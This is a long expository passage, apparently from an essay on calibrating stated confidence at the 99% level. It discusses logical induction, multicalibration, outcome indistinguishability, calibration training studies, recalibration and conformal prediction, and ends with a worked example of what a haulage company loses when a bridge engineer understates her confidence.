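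Self-referential sentences can act like the opponent in Oakes's example, who makes every forecast wrong. Suppose the nth sentence is "the probability of this sentence on day n is below 80%". Assigning it a probability below 80% makes it true, and assigning any other makes it false. The inductor's probabilities converge to 80%, sometimes slightly above it and sometimes slightly below, and no efficient trader can predict which. The inductor doesn't need to randomise because the traders, like critics who pool nearby forecasts smoothly, can't react sharply to tiny differences in probability.

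The inductor's current probabilities also become consistent with its predictions of its later ones. Its probability for a sentence approaches the average of the probabilities it might assign later, weighted by its current estimate of how likely each one is. For example, it might assign 10% today to a claim about a distant digit, with a 10% chance that this will become 100% once someone has calculated the digit and a 90% chance that it will become 0%. Conditional on its later probability being above 95%, its current probability is at least about 95%.

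The inductor is still not certain that it is right. It treats its later probabilities as more reliable because they will rest on more computation, so it expects them to correct some of its current ones. In the long run, its probability for any sentence that has no proof also stays below 100%, including the claim that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. The inductor comes to assign a high probability to there being no contradiction within any particular length of proof, however enormous, but it never becomes certain that none exists at all.

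### Limits of logical induction

All these guarantees concern the long run. You could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and it would still satisfy the definition. So the fact that a program is a logical inductor is no reason to believe a 99% probability that it gives today.

No one can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could tell you, for any provable sentence and any level of confidence below 100%, a day after which the price would always exceed that level. You could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the price fell short of after the day given for it. One search would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence eventually stays below some level short of 100%. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can determine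 whether every sentence is provable.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To test a set of prices, it checks every combination of true and false for the sentences that the firm is trading. With 300 sentences, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and it may have to repeat this for a huge number of price sets. It also can't focus on the sentences that someone needs to know about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that a stricter time limit for the traders would give a faster but "dumber" inductor.

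### Multicalibration

A more practical approach is to choose the tests in advance and require the forecasts to pass them within a stated tolerance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed this approach to prevent unfair predictions. A bank's program might predict a 30% chance of loan repayment for everyone in a poor neighbourhood. If 30% of them would repay, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood but unfair to residents whose records show they are very likely to repay.

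Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Among the members of a group who receive a forecast of v, the fraction for whom the event happens must be within a tolerance α of v. The formal definition exempts forecast values that very few members of the group receive. Groups may overlap, and the collection can be very large. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, there are about 63 million groups defined by the answers to four of them, such as homeowners under 40 with a steady job and no debts.

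The groups must be identifiable in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a city where the forecast is an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor's complaint that the forecasts were much too high for the two sunny days doesn't reveal a fault in them, because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

The algorithm looks for a group and a forecast value where the hit rate differs from the forecast by more than α, moves those forecasts to the observed hit rate, and repeats the search. In the earlier example, 900 simple sums and 100 guesses about history were all stated at 99%, and all the sums but only 90 of the guesses were right. With α set to two percentage points, the algorithm leaves the sums at 99% and lowers the guesses to 90%.

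The process eventually ends, even though a patch for one group can worsen the forecasts for another that overlaps it, because every patch lowers the overall Brier score. Moving a set of forecasts by a distance d to their observed hit rate reduces the total squared error by d² for each forecast. In the example, the total falls by 100 × 0.09² = 0.81, from 9.90 to 9.09. Since the total can't go below zero, the number of large patches is limited. Because each patch lowers the Brier score, developers can also make any existing forecaster multicalibrated without worsening its score.

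### The cost of more tests

Suppose every group contains at least a share γ of the population, and a program of size s can decide who belongs to each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that there is a forecaster, multicalibrated to within α, whose size is at most a constant times s/(α⁴γ). This bound doesn't depend on how complicated the world is. But if α is one percentage point and γ is 10%, the bound is a billion times s, times the constant.

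To find the patches, the algorithm checks every group, so 63 million groups take 63 million checks per round. Some collections allow shortcuts, but in general the task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule in the collection that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of checks. It is proportional to the natural logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 18 for 63 million groups.

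A tighter tolerance requires much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established, up to logarithmic factors, how the amount of data needed depends on the permitted error ε. Here ε is the largest ECE permitted in any group, with each group's error weighted by its share of the population. The table shows the data needed for an error of one percentage point. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparison.

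| Goal or method | Data needed | At ε = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, methods from 2022 | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 100 trillion |

Plain calibration is easy because a forecaster can estimate the overall average and repeat it every time. The same method works separately in each part of the population if the number of groups is fixed. The higher ε⁻³ requirement appears when the number of groups grows as the tolerance shrinks, even if that number grows very slowly.

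Calibration within groups is also harder than plain calibration when forecasters learn the outcomes as they go. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that any method can be forced to make a total error of at least the order of T^(2/3) over T forecasts. Methods from 2025 match this bound apart from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration allows slightly lower error because forecasters can misstate their beliefs to cancel earlier errors. Three groups are enough to prevent this, one for forecasts well above the true probability, one for those well below it and one for those close to it. Deliberate misstatements fall into the first two groups, and the errors within each of these have the same sign, so they add up.

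Even a forecaster who gives correct probabilities will show some calibration error by chance. In the proof, a million forecasts would use about 100 different probabilities, 10,000 times each. The number of events at each probability would typically differ from the expected number by about 40, which is an average error of roughly 0.4 percentage points.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Another way to judge forecasts is to ask whether anyone could tell real outcomes from simulated ones. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts each patient's probability of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes. In the simulation, a computer marks a patient with a 70% forecast as "survived" with probability 70%. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if, for every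 test in a chosen class, the probability that the test outputs "real" differs by at most ε between the two cases.

Forecasts can pass every feasible test even if the outcomes are not random. Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation on their files can separate the two groups. A 50% survival forecast for every patient then passes every feasible test, and nobody with the same computing power can do better. The same reasoning justifies the 10% forecast for a distant digit of pi.

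Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the board. At the first level, it sees only the patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the forecast for each patient. At the third, it can obtain the program's forecasts for patients it invents, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, with tests in place of groups.

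For the first two levels, there is always a forecasting program of size at most a constant times s/ε², where s is now the size of the tests. At the third level, if each test can use q forecasts, the bound rises to s × q^(c/ε²), where c is a constant. At an error of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000, so even two forecasts per test make the bound astronomically large. Under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, some rapid growth of this kind is unavoidable at the top two levels.

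### One claim at 99%

A reasoner who uses these methods can say that her probabilities are calibrated against certain tests, on certain questions, with a certain amount of computation. This is a more modest claim than saying they are correct, but other people can check it, which makes it far more useful than a coherent forecaster's certainty about her own calibration. Multicalibration also partly solves the problem of choosing a comparison group. If a 99% claim belongs to ten groups in the collection, close to 99% of a multicalibrated forecaster's 99% claims in each group come true, so nobody has to decide which group is the right one.

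The guarantee is still weak for a single claim at 99%. A tolerance of one percentage point allows a hit rate of 98%, which means twice as many errors as stated. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth of a point would multiply the data needed by 1,000, to about a billion cases by the same rough estimate.

The tests can also miss errors in rare claims, as any limit on ECE can. Suppose that 1% of a program's forecasts are at 99%, and that a fifth of those are false. The obvious test counts cases where the forecast was 99% and the event didn't happen. These make up 0.2% of the real cases and 0.01% of the simulated ones. The difference is only 0.19 percentage points, so the program passes if the allowed error is one point, although its 99% claims are right only 80% of the time.

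The right probability also depends on how much computation the reasoner has done. As in the dispute over whether 53 is prime, one more check can turn a reasonable 99% into near certainty or show that the claim is false. A listener with a faster computer, or a test the speaker never thought of, may have good reason to reject the speaker's 99% claim even if she has passed every test she chose.

Most people have far too little data to run every available test. If a person sorted her 99% claims into 63 million groups, nearly all the groups would be empty, and hardly any would contain the 299 claims, all correct, needed to support 99%.

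## Bringing stated confidence into line with the record

A person whose 99% claims are right 85% of the time can try to judge better, or keep judging as before and correct the numbers afterwards. Training and better questions may improve her judgement. Correcting the numbers takes only a record of past claims, and it works on a language model as well as on a person. Most of these methods have reduced average overconfidence, but few researchers have tested them at 99%.

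### Training

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, put volunteers through 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A shorter course of three sessions gave the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

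Three months to a year later, 15 of these people took a new test of 500 general-knowledge questions. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) compared them with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence. The last column of the table shows average confidence minus the hit rate, in percentage points.

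| Group | Answers given 100% | Hit rate of those answers | Overall overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 85% | 5.7 |
| Trained | 9.6% | 96% | −2.9 |
| Experts | 7.7% | 97% | −6.8 |

A 96% hit rate is far better than 85%, but it still means four times as many errors as even a 99% claim allows. The experts had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they were underconfident overall, yet they were still too sure of the answers they called certain. The comparison is also rough, because nobody assigned people to the three groups at random and the test happened to be about as hard as the ones the trained group had practised on, which may have made that group look better calibrated than it was.

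The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, randomly assigned some forecasters to take a one-hour online course before they began. The course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for common biases. It also tested their knowledge and showed them how accurate their confidence had been. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years.

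Among people who worked alone, average overconfidence was 4.3 points without the course and 2.0 points with it, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. In online teams of about 15 people, average overconfidence was 2.8 points without the course and 0.7 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The course did not fix overconfidence in forecasts made with complete certainty. These forecasts made up 7.8% of the total and came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made at 95%. Accuracy dropped as stated confidence approached 100% in all four groups, with or without training or a team. Many of the errors came from people who claimed near certainty soon after a question opened. The organisers had chosen difficult questions, so such early confidence was rarely justified. Extra years of forecasting didn't improve calibration either.

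Two trials from 2025 tested much shorter training. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the survey of national security officials, Friedman had a random half of some groups spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. The 689 officials who read this averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. About nine tenths of the improvement came from stating less confidence. Even the better score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

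*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, in which giving people feedback on their performance did not improve their calibration.

Training can also make some people's calibration worse. Kelly and Mandel (2024) trained intelligence analysts with a course of six videos. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), the course helped overconfident analysts with estimates, but on some tasks it made underconfident analysts more underconfident. If training mainly teaches people to lower their numbers, it will worsen the calibration of those whose numbers are already too low.

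### Changing the question

In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, asking people to list reasons for and against each answer reduced their average overconfidence, but most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or 100%.

Changing the question makes a bigger difference to ranges. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked people to consider every possible value. Participants predicted the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead by dividing 100% among bins that ran from below 40°F, through 40–49, 50–59 and so on, to 110 or above. The researchers then built a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighbouring bins until the total reached 90%, using only part of the last bin if necessary.

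| Quantity | Hit rate of ordinary 90% ranges | Hit rate of 90% ranges built from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 29% | 74% |
| Year a US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

The ranges improved because they were wider, not because people had a better idea of the answer. For the presidents, the average width rose from 18 years to 36, but the midpoints were no closer to the truth. People who had used the bins first also gave wider ordinary ranges afterwards, averaging 21 years instead of 16, which suggested that the exercise had changed how they thought.

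Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted this. People shown a row of bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even those they consider impossible, and this alone would widen the ranges. So Hu and Simmons asked people for a best guess, had some of them fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess the same way. In ten experiments on sports results and other people's preferences, filling in the bins sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the wider ranges afterwards.

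Both results can be true. An engineer who needs a range that contains the answer may not care why her colleagues spread their probabilities widely. But a manager who wants staff to be less sure of their best guesses should not expect the bins to help.

Neither team tested 99% ranges, and the bins have a weakness at that level. Suppose someone puts 8%, 23%, 48% and 21% in four neighbouring bins and nothing in the rest. Her 99% range covers nearly all of those four bins, and she has given the answer no chance of lying outside them. To do better, she would have to decide whether a distant bin deserves 1%, 0.1% or nothing, which is the kind of judgement people find hardest.

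Asking for the two ends of a range separately is simpler but less reliable. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which this raised the share of 80% ranges that contained the true value from 39% to 57%. It made no difference in Pittsburgh.

It may also help to ask about the opposite claim. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. A team could ask some members about the claim and others about its opposite, then scale the answers down to add up to 100%. If one person gives the claim 99% and another gives its opposite 11%, the 99% becomes 90%.

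### Recalibrating from past results

Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the hit rate that such statements have had. In logistic recalibration, the correction is a straight line in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

A computer picks the values of a and b that would have given the best log score on past claims. Suppose a forecaster has made 200 claims at 90%, of which 150 were true, and 110 claims at 99%, of which 100 were true. In the best fit, b is very close to 0.5 and a is very close to zero, so the formula roughly halves her log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of her odds. Her 90%, or 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. Her 99%, or 99 to 1, becomes about 10 to 1, or 91%. If she now says 99.9% for the first time, the formula turns it into about 97%.

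Isotonic recalibration uses the hit rates themselves, without assuming a straight line, and merges neighbouring groups whose hit rates are out of order, as the calibration curves of Dimitriadis and colleagues do. It gives the same 75% and 91% here, but it has no data at 99.9%. If the forecaster then makes three claims at 99.9% and all are true, isotonic recalibration will turn her next 99.9% into 100%, which three claims can't justify. The logistic formula stays at about 97%, because the other 310 claims largely determine the line.

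But the line may be wrong where there is little or no data. The volunteers in the 1977 study were right at most 96% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one. Halving the log-odds would have changed those odds to 1,000 to 1, or 99.9%, which is still too high. No rising line would fit the Good Judgment Project's forecasts either, because those made at 100% came true less often than those made at 95%. Isotonic recalibration would at least assign both groups the same probability.

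Data is scarcest where the correction matters most. With ten misses in 110 claims, the forecaster's true hit rate on 99% claims could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. If she had made only 11 such claims and missed one, the formula would still give 91%, but the true rate could be from 59% to nearly 100%.

Recalibration usually gets rid of 99% claims instead of making them reliable. To get a corrected figure of 99%, this forecaster would have to say 99.99%, which she has never done. She can keep some 99% claims only if she finds a way to tell which ones are safe. Suppose she looked up the facts behind 60 of the 110 claims and relied on memory for the rest, and all ten errors came from memory. Her claims from memory would then warrant 80% confidence. The ones she looked up may well warrant 99%, though 60 claims without a miss rule out only hit rates below about 95%.

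She also has to record her first reaction, before any correction. If she learns to say 91% where she used to say 99%, and an assistant then applies the old formula to the 91%, the figure will fall to 76%. Keeping the first reaction separate answers Dawid's objection to recalibration, because the 99% then serves only as evidence.

Developers can correct a language model's probabilities in a similar way with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. On a yes-or-no question, setting T to 2 halves the log-odds. For their token probabilities, Epstein and colleagues chose the T that gave the best interval score on past questions.

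### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects ranges and comes with a mathematical guarantee. For 99% ranges, one version works as follows:

1. Collect n past cases in which the forecaster gave a range from L to U and the true value turned out to be y.
2. Give each case a score, the larger of L − y and y − U. A positive score is the distance by which the range missed. A negative score means that the range contained the value.
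3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k = ⌈0.99(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For the next case, report the range from L − q to U + q.

If q is 6 degrees, a range of 60 to 70 for tomorrow's high in Denver becomes 54 to 76. If q is negative, the range shrinks.

The new range will contain the true value with a probability of at least 99%, as long as the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of being no higher than q is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 99%. This argument doesn't depend on how the forecaster chose her ranges, so it holds even if she is badly overconfident.

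The method needs at least 99 past cases to give a finite 99% range, so a finance chief who predicts the stock market once a year would need 99 years of predictions. With 98 cases, 0.99 × 99 is 98.01, which rounds up to 99. There is no 99th score, so the only range with the guarantee is all numbers. With 99 cases, 0.99 × 100 is exactly 99, so q is the highest score. A 99.9% range needs 999 cases, and a 99.99% range needs 9,999.

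With only 99 cases, the highest score, which belongs to the worst miss on record, sets the width of every new range. The 99% is an average over all the records the forecaster might have had. If the cases are independent, her corrected ranges have a 37% chance of containing the true value less than 99% of the time, and a 5% chance of containing it less than 97% of the time. Using the highest score from 299 cases would reduce the 37% to 5%, in line with the rule of three. FermiEval had 500 past questions, so the fifth-highest score set the width, and the correction cut the models' average interval score at 99% by more than half.

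The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases. If one day in ten is stormy, the corrected ranges could contain the temperature on every calm day but only 90% of stormy days, and the overall rate would still be 99%. The forecaster can correct the stormy days separately, but then she needs data from 99 stormy days.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because the cases are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the forecaster collects her record in summer and uses it in winter, when the weather is harder to predict. If her forecast is off by more on one winter day in ten than it was on any summer day, her "99%" ranges will be right 90% of the time, and she won't be able to tell from the calculation. The same can happen when a market crashes or a company replaces the model behind a chatbot.

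For yes-or-no questions, conformal prediction gives a set of answers, which may be "yes", "no" or both. A set containing both is never wrong, but it does not help the user. Suppose the method gives both answers in 900 of 1,000 cases and a single answer in the other 100, ten of which are wrong. It meets its 99% target overall, but its single answers are right only 90% of the time. For a user who sees a single answer, the accuracy of single answers is the relevant figure.

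### Reporting the figure

People make better decisions when the confidence they see is accurate. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with the help of an AI system, and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. But a reader can't tell from a single percentage whether it rests on a long record, a calculation or a feeling.

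The simplest safeguard is to cap probabilities at what the record supports, but the same record can justify different caps. If all of 100 claims were correct, the rule of three rules out only hit rates below 97%, while someone who began by treating every hit rate as equally likely would give the next claim 99%. The 97% cap suits someone promising a minimum standard, and 99% is a better estimate for someone deciding what to do. Under either cap, a claim that warrants 99.99% gets the same stated probability as one that warrants 99%.

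A forecaster can avoid this by giving her record beside the figure, as in "99%, with four misses in 150 earlier claims at this level". The reader can then see that about 97% of her earlier claims were right and decide how much to correct. This works only if she counts every earlier claim of the same kind, because she could always select a group of claims that makes her record look better. It doesn't help with a first claim on an unfamiliar subject.

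When a probability comes from a calculation, reporting two figures is better. The engineer in the earlier example could say that her calculation gives the bridge a 99.99% chance of holding, but her overall figure is 99% because she allows for a 2% chance of a serious flaw in the calculation. A reader who knows that a second engineer has checked the work can then adjust the overall figure. If she reported only the 99%, the reader couldn't tell whether her doubt was about the bridge or the calculation.

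Declining to answer makes sense when someone else is better placed to judge, as when a family doctor sends a patient to a specialist. Otherwise it usually wastes information, because a person who can't justify 99% confidence can often justify 90%. Someone who declines often should report how often, because skipping hard questions raises her hit rate on the ones she answers.

### The cost of underclaiming

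These precautions tend to lower the stated confidence, which can be expensive. Suppose a haulage company wants to send a heavy load over the engineer's bridge. A detour costs $20,000, and a collapse would cost $10 million.

| Chance that the bridge holds | Expected loss from crossing | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 99.99% | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The company should take the detour if the engineer's confidence in the bridge is 99% and cross if it is 99.99%. The break-even point is 99.8%. If the correct figure is 99.99% but the engineer never states more than 99%, the company wastes an average of $19,000 per trip. Over 10,000 such trips, it would spend $200 million on detours to avoid about one collapse costing $10 million.

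Overclaiming costs more in this case. If the engineer says 99.99% and the right figure is 99%, crossing costs the company $80,000 more on average than the detour. If the company is unsure which figure is right, it should take the detour whenever it thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that it's 99%. Underclaiming would cost more if the detour were expensive enough or a collapse cheap enough.

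General advice to be less confident isn't enough to make such a decision. Friedman recommends that officials treat an outcome they think is probable as closer to 60% than to 90% likely. This advice suits people whose 90% claims are true less than 60% of the time, but an engineer with a good record who followed it would detour every truck.

The company may do better to pay for another check. Suppose a second engineer charges $5,000 for an independent calculation that also has a 2% chance of a serious flaw. If the two calculations agree, the chance that both are flawed is about one in 2,500, and the chance of a collapse falls from about 1% to about 0.03%. The expected loss from crossing is then about $3,000, so the check and the crossing together cost about $8,000, less than half the price of the detour. But if both engineers relied on the same faulty survey of the bridge, the second calculation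 would add very little.
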